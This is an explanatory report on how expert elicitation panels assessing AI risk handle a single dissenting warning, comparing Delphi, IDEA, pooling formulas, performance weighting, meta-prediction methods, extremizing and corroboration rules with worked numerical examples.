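# Handling Lone Dissenting Warnings in Expert Elicitation about AI Risk

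## Lone warnings and how expert panels reach a single result

Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain judgments, often probabilities, from experts when data are scarce. A panel of specialists answers the same questions, and an organiser turns the answers into one result that a regulator or a company can use. Suppose a panel of twelve rates the chance that a new AI system will help someone cause mass harm within a year. Eleven members call the risk negligible. The twelfth has tested the system herself and says it can guide a novice through the one laboratory step at which, in her experience, attempts to grow a dangerous pathogen usually fail.

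She is giving a lone warning, which is a claim by one panel member that a danger is real or much larger than the others judge. If she is right, a report of "negligible risk" leaves out something the panel knew. But she may have underestimated how hard every other step is, and then a panel that adopts her view raises a false alarm. Nobody can tell at the time which is true, so it matters a good deal how the procedure treats her answer.

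This is likely to happen in AI risk. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, describe elicitation as a tool for critical decisions where data are absent or uninformative. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, find that AI is such a case, since few data exist on harms directly traceable to AI systems. They also suspect that fewer experts know both AI and biology than know both AI and cybersecurity. A panel on AI and pathogens might contain only one person who knows both fields, and her lone dissent would then be little evidence that she is wrong.

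### Delphi, from first questionnaire to final report

The best-known procedure is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds, seeing a summary of the group's answers between rounds and revising their own if they wish. In *The Delphi Method*, Linstone and Turoff (1975) describe a small "monitor team" that writes the questionnaires for a larger group of respondents and summarises their replies.

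*RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) sets out the steps, which are applied here to the panel of twelve. The process often opens with a "Round 0" of open questions, such as how this system could cause mass harm. The monitor team merges the suggestions and turns them into closed questions, usually with a numerical scale. Each member then answers alone and gives reasons. The team sends each member a summary with the median or mean, the spread, the reasons and, in the better studies, the member's own earlier answers. Members answer the same questions again, and the cycle may repeat, though two or three rounds are generally enough. Some teams continue until the members agree, but Khodyakov and colleagues generally advise against that because it can force agreement and hide disagreements that matter.

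An aggregation rule, a formula such as the median or the mean, then combines the individual estimates into one. Many Delphi studies also set a consensus threshold, the share of agreement a panel must reach before a statement counts as its finding. One version requires 75% of answers to be above 7 on a scale from 1 to 9. If a finding of low risk required 75% of answers to be below 3, "negligible" would pass with eleven out of twelve answers, or 92%. The report lists the final statements with their ratings.

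A "policy Delphi" is meant to map disagreement rather than produce agreement, and its organisers deliberately recruit people with opposed or extreme views. It would suit the twelfth expert much better, but a regulator who needs one number may not commission it.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate, is a modified Delphi method. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested it on 14 questions about future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups.

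Participants first clarify what each question means, then privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Because people's confidence levels differ, the organisers rescale every interval to 80% confidence. For example, if someone gives a best guess of 5 and bounds of 2 and 10 with 60% confidence, the rescaled bounds are 1 and about 11.7, because each side stretches by 80/60. Each group then sees its members' estimates on an anonymous graph and discusses them. In the reef study, this took ten days by email, and for one question the facilitator asked people at both the low and the high end to explain their reasoning. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average these.

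IDEA does not require experts to agree at any stage. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, an exercise to spot emerging issues, used IDEA without seeking consensus and kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort individual judgments. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, which covered AI among other subjects, followed the same practice with 33 participants from eight countries. Murray and colleagues have since applied the protocol to AI risk. Under IDEA, the twelfth expert can keep her estimate to the end without obstructing anyone, but it is still averaged with the others, and the average does not include her reasons.

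### Telling a warning from other odd answers

An outlier is an answer far from the rest of the panel's, whether it is right or wrong. Lone warnings are usually outliers, but so are many other answers.

Some lone dissenters are less worried than the rest of the panel, as when eleven members see a serious danger and one sees none. That member may also be right, but ignoring this kind of dissent has different consequences because the panel is already alert to the danger.

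Other disagreements come from a difference of values. Two experts may agree that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand, but one may call that negligible and the other intolerable. A panel that votes on whether a risk is "negligible" therefore mixes factual estimates with value judgments. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, a RAND report on experiments with the technique, left open whether the two differ in principle, but found large differences in practice, with value judgments being much vaguer. Hemming and colleagues note that structured protocols restrict questions to facts that experts can express as numbers and probabilities.

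The reef study has examples of two more mundane problems, misread questions and careless answers. Two of its 14 questions turned out to be ambiguous, which appears to have caused wide variation in the replies. Another question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would count per two-minute tow at a particular reef, where the actual count was 0.14. One participant answered 60, which looked like an alarm because it was more than 270 times the level that the local monitoring agency treats as the start of an outbreak (0.22). In the discussion, the participant said this was an error and changed it to 0.6. Another participant, who had thought the reef was near a different town, lowered a high estimate to 4 after checking.

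An expert can make a warning more credible, before anyone knows whether it is true, by stating a mechanism. Murray and colleagues break a misuse risk into the number of people who might attempt an attack, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. An expert who says where in such a chain the AI system changes a number gives others a specific claim to dispute. Murray and colleagues tested this on a small scale by sending a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities with reasons, after falsifying three of them. The specialist objected to all three. This is one person in one field, but it suggests that a skilled reader can find a bad step when the steps are written out.

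A member's relevant access or skill also matters, and seniority is a poor measure of it. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise was a useful predictor of accuracy. It is better to ask whether the member could see something the others could not. Such evidence is private information, as opposed to shared information, which most of the panel could have seen. The twelfth expert's test results are private until she circulates them. Delphi's founders did not seek out members like this. Khodyakov and colleagues recall that one of the founders, Olaf Helmer, thought "extreme specialists" might make poor panelists and preferred members with a broad view.

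Finally, there should be a way to check the warning, such as repeating the dissenter's test with ten novices. A warning that "these systems are becoming dangerous" may be true, but an investigator wouldn't know how to start checking it.

A hit is a real danger that is flagged, a miss is a real danger that is not flagged, and a false alarm is a flag where there is no danger. Under a corroboration requirement, a warning counts only if at least one more expert raises it independently. Escalation means passing a warning to someone who must examine and answer it, as distinct from acting as if it were true. The panel of twelve could escalate the pathogen warning and still report that most members think the risk is negligible.

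### Five places where a warning can disappear

A lone warning can disappear when a panel sets its questions, shares feedback between rounds, loses members, combines its answers, or writes its report. Most of these losses result from sensible routine procedures, and none requires anyone to act in bad faith.

A panel rates only the dangers it is asked about. When members suggest new items, according to Khodyakov and colleagues, organisers commonly add those that have "sufficient support" and do not duplicate existing ones. A suggestion from one person has the least support possible, so this practice in effect requires corroboration before the panel can rate a new danger. Lists that organisers draw up themselves can also leave out unusual dangers. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, then narrowed them down by plausibility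 and historical record. They kept a few novel ones but acknowledge a bias towards familiar scenarios, and note that experts had raised stranger possibilities, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with AI worms. They argue that novel scenarios probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. This argument is reasonable for expected losses in a normal year but weaker for rare catastrophes, and they themselves would model extreme outcomes separately.

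Feedback between rounds makes dissenters explain themselves. In the version Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, respondents outside the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) had to defend or reconsider their position. If eleven of twelve experts answer "negligible", only the twelfth has to do this. This gets her reasoning on paper, which is valuable. But she has to write a justification each round while her colleagues write nothing, and she can avoid this by changing her answer. Khodyakov and colleagues call the result "forced consensus". The spread of answers usually narrows from round to round, as Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, but the narrowing alone doesn't show whether experts were persuaded or grew tired.

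The warning can be lost sooner if organisers remove items that have reached consensus, as some do to spare the panel's time. Our panel reaches 92% agreement in the first round, so the question could be removed before anyone has read the twelfth expert's reasons. Anonymity protects her from senior colleagues, but it also conceals that she is the one who ran the tests. Khodyakov (2023), writing about Delphi's development, notes that panelists often want to know something about one another to put the answers in context.

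People also drop out of Delphi panels, and losing half the panel or more is not rare. If each of the twelve panellists independently has an even chance of leaving, the chance of losing the lone warning is one in two, while the chance of losing the majority view is one in 2,048, because all eleven people who hold it would have to leave. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 participants withdrew after the first round, mostly because they had too much other work. Hemming and colleagues left these participants' answers out of the final averages and found that including them would have made the groups slightly less accurate. An organiser can therefore have a good statistical reason to exclude dropouts' answers, even when doing so removes the panel's only warning.

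How much a lone warning changes a panel's result depends on the aggregation rule. The median of the twelve answers is the same whether the twelfth expert writes 2% or 90%. The choice of consensus measure adds an arbitrary element. Khodyakov and colleagues report a test of five common types in which the verdict ranged from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none. A mixture, the rule that Murray and colleagues use, draws on each expert's estimates equally often, so one dissenter in twelve contributes a twelfth of the final distribution. A reader who looks only at the distribution's midpoint may still miss the dissent.

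Khodyakov and colleagues observe that research teams typically concentrate on averages when they report results, and suggest also showing the answers outside the common range and quoting dissenters anonymously. But they also advise running two panels side by side and going forward with the items on which both agree, to answer the criticism that a different panel might have reached a different result. This makes the findings more dependable, but it excludes any warning that depends on one person's private information, because that person sits on only one of the panels.

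### The case for pooling

Wanting consensus is still reasonable. An organiser who suspects a mistake when one answer is far from the others will usually be right, as with the starfish outbreak, which was a typing error or something close to it. A mathematical argument also supports pooling, and Dalkey called it a "near-tautology" in his 1969 report.

Take the median first. If the truth lies above it, then every answer at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and those answers make up at least half the panel. The same holds in reverse if the truth lies below. So the median does at least as well as half the members, wherever the truth is and however the answers fall. For the mean, the errors of members who guess too high partly cancel the errors of those who guess too low. Its distance from the truth can therefore never exceed the members' average distance:

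|mean − truth| ≤ average of |answer − truth|

Either way, someone who has no way to choose between the experts does at least as well with the pooled answer as with an expert picked at random.

In the reef study, the typical group had an error score of 0.032 in the first round, against 0.042 for the typical individual (lower is better). By the second round, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the participants. Some individuals beat their groups, but their credentials would not have identified them beforehand, and their peers had not recommended the most accurate ones. The questions covered topics such as water temperature and fish catches, and the answers were available within months. The results show how well pooling handles ordinary error, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it would estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe that one member has a particular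 reason to expect.

Dalkey wrote that many heads hold at least as much relevant information as one, but also at least as much misinformation, and that a poor procedure may collect the misinformation. His comparison with a randomly chosen expert also applies only when the analyst cannot know that one expert is better informed than another. A panel of eleven people who have read about a system and one who has tested it may not meet that condition. The pooled figure may still be the best single estimate available, but the argument for pooling is not a reason to skip repeating her test.

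## What averaging does to one extreme estimate

The formula used to combine a panel's answers can alone determine whether a lone warning has any effect. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a new AI system will cause a catastrophe within a year, and nine say 1% while one says 40%. The company has agreed to delay the release if the panel's combined estimate is above 3%, which makes sense if a delay would prevent the catastrophe and do about 3% as much harm.

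The last column of the table shows how many of the ten would have to say 40%, with the rest at 1%, for the result to pass 3%.

| Formula | Pooled estimate | Above 3%? | Experts at 40% needed to pass 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | No | 5 |
| Trimmed mean (drop the highest and lowest answer) | 1% | No | 2 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | No | 3 |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.9% | Yes | 1 |

The company delays the release if its analyst uses the arithmetic mean, and goes ahead if the analyst uses any of the other three formulas. An analyst who chooses the formula after seeing the answers therefore decides whether the release is delayed.

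### What each formula assumes about the outlier

An analyst who takes the median assumes that an outlier's distance from the other answers carries no information. That assumption makes sense for mistakes such as the starfish count, but not for a reasoned warning.

The trimmed mean rests on the assumption that the most extreme answers at each end are errors. In the panel of ten, it works like a corroboration requirement, because the warning has no effect until a second expert gives a similar one. Heavy trimming can suit ordinary questions. In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2024) analysed 462 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting study that ran from 2011 to 2015 in collaboration with a US intelligence research agency. The trimmed mean came close to its best accuracy when they discarded 40% of the forecasts at each end, which would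 leave only the middle two answers in a panel of ten.

The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, equals the answer of someone who thinks exactly one of the ten experts holds the right view and gives each of them a one-in-ten chance of being that person:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%

The dissenter contributes 4 of the 4.9 percentage points, so the result would stay above 3% even if all nine colleagues said zero. Under linear pooling, no member can veto an outcome. This protects a lone warning, although *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists it as a disadvantage of the method.

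The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool, works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An estimate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 40% is odds of 2 to 3. The analyst multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back to a probability:

(1/99)^0.9 × (2/3)^0.1 ≈ 0.0154, or a probability of about 1.5%

Suppose nine experts put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 40%. Her odds are 66 times theirs, but under the geometric mean of odds she raises the pooled odds by only about half, because the tenth root of 66 is about 1.5. To push the pooled estimate above 3%, she would have to answer nearly 99.9%. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, any answer above 21% would be enough.

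There are still good reasons to use the logarithmic pool. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and sees nothing, another looks under the second and sees nothing, and each then splits nearly all the probability between the two beds they haven't checked. The arithmetic mean gives the third bed about 50%. The logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, which is much more reasonable because it uses both observations. Logarithmic pooling also typically beats linear pooling on real-world data. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives a theoretical argument that, under a logarithmic scoring rule, this pool guarantees the largest possible improvement over trusting an expert picked at random.

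But the monster example depends on each expert having seen something different. If the nine experts at 1% have all read the same public reports, the formula still counts their answers as nine separate estimates against the dissenter's one.

Logarithmic pooling is riskier still when the lone dissenter is reassuring. Suppose nine experts say 40% and the tenth says one in a million. The arithmetic mean is 36%, but the logarithmic pool is 15%. If the tenth expert is overconfident enough to say zero, the arithmetic mean is still 36%, but the logarithmic pool falls to zero despite the other nine warnings, because it multiplies the estimates together.

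Analysts usually avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, but Powell and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. Replacing the tenth expert's zero with 1% gives a pool of about 30%, while replacing it with 0.05% gives about 25%. If the danger is rare, using 1% also makes an expert who says zero count as more worried than one who says one in a thousand.

### Keeping the disagreement as a mixture

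An analyst can also report the answers as a distribution instead of a single number. A mixture distribution for the panel of ten puts 90% weight on a risk of 1% and 10% weight on a risk of 40%. Its mean is still 4.9%, but a reader can see that the panel did not agree on a risk near 5%.

Keeping the mixture also lets later evidence change the dissenter's weight. Suppose a follow-up test gives a result that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. This result fits the 40% view better than the 1% view, so by Bayes' rule the dissenter's weight rises from 10% to about 32%, and the overall chance rises from 4.9% to 34%. If each expert instead updates separately and the analyst then averages their estimates with equal weights, the overall chance is only 17%. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) calls this dependence on the order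 of the steps a known inconsistency of linear pooling.

The logarithmic pool gives 13% in either order, but it has a different inconsistency, and no formula can avoid both. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, two experts give the first of three outcomes 60% and 75%. The logarithmic pool for that outcome is 75% when the question lists all three outcomes, but 68% when the organiser asks only whether the first outcome will happen.

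Mixtures matter more when a risk has several steps. Murray and colleagues draw all the numbers in each simulated run from a single expert, which keeps each expert's estimates together. Suppose an attack needs three steps, and nine experts give each step a 20% chance while the tenth gives each 80%. Drawing all three estimates from one expert at a time gives an overall chance of 5.8%. Averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 1.8%, because this blends the dissenter's consistently high estimates with her colleagues' lower ones at every step.

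Reducing the result to a single figure can still hide the disagreement. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) uses a mixture to combine experts' opinions on how well a security measure works, specifically to preserve disagreement. Its model then carries forward only the most cautious of four numbers: the mean and the median, each with and without weights for expertise. A company that did the same with the panel of ten would use 4.9%, not 1%.

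### Cooke's performance weighting

None of these formulas distinguishes an informed outlier from a mistaken one. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, published in 1991, is designed to do so by testing the experts. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the steps.

Before the real questions, each expert answers "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. For each one, the expert usually gives three values, which the truth should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges that should catch the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst then calculates

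T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true values that fell in range k, and pₖ is the share that should have. The expert's calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a T at least this large through bad luck. The analyst multiplies this by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are, and the product is the expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off gets no weight. The result is a weighted arithmetic mean.

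Calibration scores fall steeply as more true values land outside an expert's outer bounds. With 20 seed questions, about two should land outside. An expert with four outside, two at each end, and the rest evenly split scores about 0.62. With ten outside, five at each end, the score is about 0.0001. Calleo examined 45 published studies and found that 75% of the 453 experts scored below 0.05. The method typically puts nearly all the weight on one or two people. In one study of political violence, every expert who answered all the questions scored below 0.001, yet one received 98% of the weight.

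Cooke's method can therefore give a lone dissenter all the weight. In the panel of ten, she needs just over 5% of it to raise the combined figure above 3%. But if all the weight goes to one expert, and the dissenter's test results are no better or worse than her colleagues', she has a nine-in-ten chance of getting none.

The test also has little bearing on her warning. Seed questions have known answers, so they cannot include the catastrophe itself, and they measure how well an expert judges ordinary uncertainty rather than whether she has seen something important. Studies also use few of them, with a median of ten. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument by Bolger and Rowe that ten is too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Related questions provide less information than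 the same number of independent ones. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions in the political violence study provided about as much information as 11 independent ones.

In Calleo's simulations, weights with the usual cut-off did little or no better on new questions than equal weights, while weights without a cut-off reduced error by 13% to 19%. This is a reason to drop the cut-off, and doing so also leaves more experts with some influence. Neither version gives much weight to an expert who is right about a rare event unless she also happens to do well on the test.

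### The "surprisingly popular" answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a method that needs no test questions. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The analyst then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect almost everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. The average prediction for the "yes" vote is therefore higher than the actual "yes" vote, so the method's answer is "no".

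To see why this might work in general, suppose 60% of people would vote yes if the true answer were no, and 90% would if it were yes. Respondents know these figures but not the true answer, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. If the true answer is no, the actual yes vote is 60%, below their predictions. The proof assumes infinitely many ideal respondents who reason this way.

Across 490 questions on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. In the art study it lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%, which is still more than the 10% that a lone expert has in a panel of ten.

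Her warning can still win. Suppose the ten experts vote on whether the risk is above 3%, and she alone says yes. If her colleagues expect 2% of the panel to say yes and she expects 20%, the average prediction is 3.8%. The actual share is 10%, which is higher, so "yes" wins. If her colleagues expect 10%, perhaps because they think every panel has one pessimist, the average prediction is 11%, which is above the actual share, so "no" wins.

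*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) uses similar predictions to set weights. Each person's weight is proportional to the gap between their own estimate and their prediction of the others' average. Suppose all ten experts predict an average of 2%. The dissenter's gap is then 38 points and each colleague's is 1 point, so she gets 81% of the weight and the pooled estimate rises to about 33%. In the paper's test on 500 true-or-false science statements, a version of this method beat the simple average by 6.6 points on a 100-point accuracy scale.

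These methods can select the answer of a single correct expert with no track record, but they can just as easily select one that someone ticked by mistake, because that answer is also more popular than predicted. With ten people, there is no way to tell a small informed minority from one person's mistake, and the mathematical guarantee does not apply. In Prelec and colleagues' simulations, majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time.

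Results are also weaker for future events than for known facts. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the method on American football games, elections and basketball games, none of which were rare events. Among all participants in the football study, it was right 51.4% of the time, against 53.9% for a majority vote. Among those who did best on a knowledge quiz, it did slightly better than a majority vote, at 60.2% against 59.0%. It also did slightly better among quiz-tested experts on elections and in a knowledgeable group of basketball fans. Among self-rated politics experts, it did worse than a majority vote.

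Murray and colleagues have used language models as simulated experts, but the method may suit AI panellists even less. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) finds that the method does worse than a majority vote at combining language models' answers.

### Extremizing

Extremizing moves a pooled forecast further from a reference point, often 50%. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds and each arrives at a probability of two-thirds, or odds of 2 to 1. The right combined forecast is also two-thirds if they have seen the same evidence, but if they have seen separate evidence, their odds multiply to 4 to 1, which is a probability of four-fifths. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) therefore recommends extremizing more when forecasters' information overlaps less.

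A common version changes a pooled probability p to

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is greater than 1. Martinie and colleagues used 2.5, which earlier work had found best for crowds that included expert forecasters. Applied to the panel's arithmetic mean, this turns 4.9% into 0.06%, which is far below the action threshold and lower than any of the ten experts' own estimates.

The result depends heavily on the reference point. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue for moving forecasts away from the average level for such events rather than from an arbitrary midpoint. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, warn that moving forecasts away from 50% can make them worse when everyone shares a biased starting point. If the analyst thinks such catastrophes normally have a 0.1% chance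 and stretches the odds away from that figure by the same factor, 4.9% becomes 95%. Neither 0.06% nor 95% summarizes the panel sensibly, and nobody knows the right reference point for an unprecedented event.

Powell and colleagues tried to make extremizing sensitive to minorities. Their method checks whether the forecasts have a longer tail on one side than their average and spread would suggest, and uses past questions to learn whether to move the combined forecast towards that tail. On the Good Judgment Project questions, the average Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) was 0.098 for the simple mean, 0.061 with ordinary extremizing and 0.046 with their adjustment. The minority was better informed on average, both on these questions and on a set of general knowledge questions.

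This is evidence for listening to minorities, but the geopolitical questions had about 500 forecasters each, so a minority could be dozens of people. The adjustment also backfires on the panel of ten. The analyst compares the panel's skewness, a measure of how lopsided the answers are, with that of a standard curve with the same mean and spread. The panel's skewness is about 2.7 and the curve's is about 3.5, so the analyst would conclude that the panel's tail is too short on the high side and lower the estimate further.

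Extremizing can therefore preserve a lone expert's warning only if the analyst already has a low, well-founded reference point. Its good test results are weak evidence of how it handles rare catastrophes, partly because the more accurate formulas in Powell and colleagues' study also tended to make more extreme errors. Average scores also barely penalize the mistake that matters most here, so a formula could win a forecasting contest while routinely reducing 5% risks to 1%. If the true risk is 5%, a forecast of 1% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0016, about a tenth of the improvement that Powell and colleagues gained from their adjustment.

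## What requiring a second expert costs and saves

A panel can count warnings instead of averaging probabilities. Each expert either flags a danger or does not, and the panel raises an alarm if at least k of its n members flag it. A corroboration requirement sets k at two. Compared with acting on a single flag, this always reduces both false alarms and correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how many of the experts could have seen the danger.

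If each of two experts independently flags a risk with probability p, the chance that at least one does is p(2 − p), and the chance that both do is p². *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) uses these formulas to compare firms where either of two managers can approve a project and firms where both must approve it. Requiring both approvals lets through fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

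For a larger panel, let C(n, j) be the number of ways to choose j people from n. The chance that at least k flag is then

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, apply this formula to committees that accept or reject projects. In this report, raising an alarm corresponds to accepting a project.

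### When everyone could have seen it, and when only one could

Suppose ten experts all have access to the relevant evidence, and each flags a real danger with probability 0.3 and a harmless case with probability 0.02. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, for a real danger and 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, for a harmless case. The chance of exactly one flag is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or 12%, for a real danger and 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or 17%, for a harmless case. Subtracting gives the chance of at least two flags, which is 85% for a real danger and 1.6% for a harmless case. Requiring a second flag therefore removes nine-tenths of the false alarms and an eighth of the hits, which is a good trade-off for many purposes.

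Now suppose only one specialist can detect the danger. If it is real, she flags it with probability 0.7. Her nine colleagues each flag 2% of cases whether or not the danger is real, and she flags 2% of harmless cases. The false alarm rates are the same as before, but the hit rates are very different.

| Flags required | False alarms | Hits, shared information | Hits, private information |
|---|---|---|---|
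| 1 | 18% | 97% | 75% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 85% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 62% | 0.9% |
| 6 (a majority) | under 0.001% | 4.7% | under 0.001% |

Most of the remaining hits in the private case happen by luck, when the specialist flags the danger and a colleague who cannot see it flags the same system by mistake. The colleague's flag is not evidence of danger, since the colleague would have been just as likely to flag the system if it were harmless.

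An organiser who knows which expert is the specialist can do much better by acting on her flag and ignoring the other nine experts. This catches 70% of real dangers with a false alarm rate of 2%. If the experts are anonymous, though, the organiser may not know which one she is.

These rates are invented for illustration, though fields such as cancer screening have measured their own rates. Whatever the exact figures, the contrast between the last two columns arises whenever the people who must corroborate a warning have no access to what prompted it.

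### How much worse a miss has to be

Suppose 5% of the systems the panel assesses are dangerous, so that 1,000 assessments include 50 dangerous systems and 950 that are not. Requiring a second flag avoids about 158 false alarms, whether the experts' information is shared or private. With shared information, it also adds about six misses, so the one-flag rule is better only if a miss is more than about 26 times as harmful as a false alarm (158 divided by 6.05). With private information, it adds about 31 misses, and the break-even ratio falls to about 5.

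The two rules differ only when exactly one expert flags. Sah and Stiglitz use this kind of comparison to find the best k, the number of flags to require. They raise k until the cases that the next increase would exclude are worth including. For the ten experts with shared information, requiring two flags is best if a miss is between about 1.2 and 26 times as bad as a false alarm. Below a ratio of 1.2, the panel should wait for a third flag. Above 26 it should act on one flag, and above about 550 it should act even if none of the ten experts flags, because the remaining risk is still too high.

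The base rate matters just as much. If only one system in a thousand is dangerous, the break-even ratio rises to about 1,400 with shared information and 265 with private information. Corroboration is therefore easier to justify when danger is rarer, and harder to justify when the potential harm is more severe. Catastrophic AI risks are extreme in both rarity and severity, and neither is well measured, so this calculation alone cannot determine whether to require corroboration.

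It also assumes that false alarms don't affect how people respond to later alarms. At the 5% base rate with shared information, 78% of the alarms under the one-flag rule are false, compared with 27% under the two-flag rule. At the higher rate, people who must respond to alarms may stop taking them seriously and ignore some of the correct ones.

### Experts who adapt to the rule

The calculations so far assume that experts flag at the same rate under either rule. Signal detection theory lets that rate vary. In its simplest form, each expert receives a noisy reading of how dangerous a case is and flags the case if the reading is above a threshold. The readings follow a bell curve, centered higher when the danger is real than when it is not. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms. An expert's accuracy therefore depends on how far apart the two curves are, which reflects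 skill and evidence, and on where the expert chooses to set the threshold.

For the ten experts with shared information, the curves are about 1.53 standard deviations apart. Suppose the organiser introduces the two-flag rule and tells everyone to flag more freely, so that each expert flags 55% of real dangers and 8% of harmless cases. The panel then has the same 18% false alarm rate as under the one-flag rule, but catches 99.5% of real dangers instead of 97%. Requiring a second flag can therefore improve on the one-flag rule, provided members know that one flag is no longer enough and lower their thresholds accordingly.

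If everyone lowers their threshold by the same amount, the specialist flags 88% of real dangers, but the panel catches only 48% because her colleagues, though they flag more often, still do so at random. The one-flag rule catches 75% with the same false alarm rate.

Experts can do better still if they share their readings instead of only a yes or no. Averaging ten independent readings makes the gap between the curves √10 times as large relative to the noise. With a false alarm rate of 1.6%, the panel with shared information would catch 99.6% of real dangers, compared with 85% when it counts flags. In the private case, the panel catches only 9% with the same unweighted average, because nine uninformative readings dilute the one that matters. Sah and Stiglitz assume yes-or-no signals because they consider it impossible for everyone to share all their information. A small panel can come closer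 to full sharing than a large firm can, but it has to circulate the specialist's evidence as well as her score.

The psychologist Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested a group version of the theory in their 1998 paper *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*. Each member of a group saw a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. Groups of five or seven did best with a simple majority and worse with stricter rules, as the theory predicted. Because every member had a display, the experiment tests the shared case. It is evidence against requiring near-unanimity, but it doesn't compare requiring one flag with requiring two.

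A simple majority is still too strict for many panels. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*. As a group grows, the share of members who flag a real danger approaches the individual hit rate, and the share who flag a harmless case approaches the individual false alarm rate. A quorum between the two rates then separates real dangers from harmless cases almost perfectly. For the ten experts, that range is 2% to 30%, well below a majority. With the right quorum, a larger group can both increase hits and reduce false alarms, as *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* found for radiologists.

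Marshall and colleagues also show that a low quorum usually works best when dangers are rare or false alarms are especially harmful. Sensible experts already require stronger evidence before warning in these cases, so a majority rule applies the same caution twice. In one simulation, where a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, a large group under majority rule hardly ever flags anything, while a quorum of 3.5% brings its accuracy close to 100%. These results support a low bar for warnings on large panels, but they assume that members are independent and equally able, so they don't cover a panel with a single informed member.

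### What nine silences are worth

When one expert warns and nine do not, the silence of the nine is evidence too. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the silence if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the silence carries no information. For example, nobody has reported seeing Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot orbiting the Sun, but it is too small to see from Earth, so nobody would have reported it even if it were there.

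Start with the ten experts who share information. A flag from one of them is 15 times as likely if the danger is real (0.3 divided by 0.02). Each silence is only 0.71 times as likely (0.7 divided by 0.98). The prior chance of danger is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, so the new odds are

(1/19) × 15 × 0.714⁹ ≈ 0.038, or a probability of about 4%

Eight silences are enough to cancel the warning, and a ninth lowers the odds of a real problem to 1 to 26, slightly below what they were before the panel met. Acting on one flag against nine silences therefore makes sense only if a miss does more than 26 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is the ratio given earlier.

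If only the specialist could have seen the danger, her colleagues would be silent 98% of the time either way. Their silence has a ratio of 1 and drops out:

(1/19) × (0.7/0.02) ≈ 1.84, or a probability of about 65%

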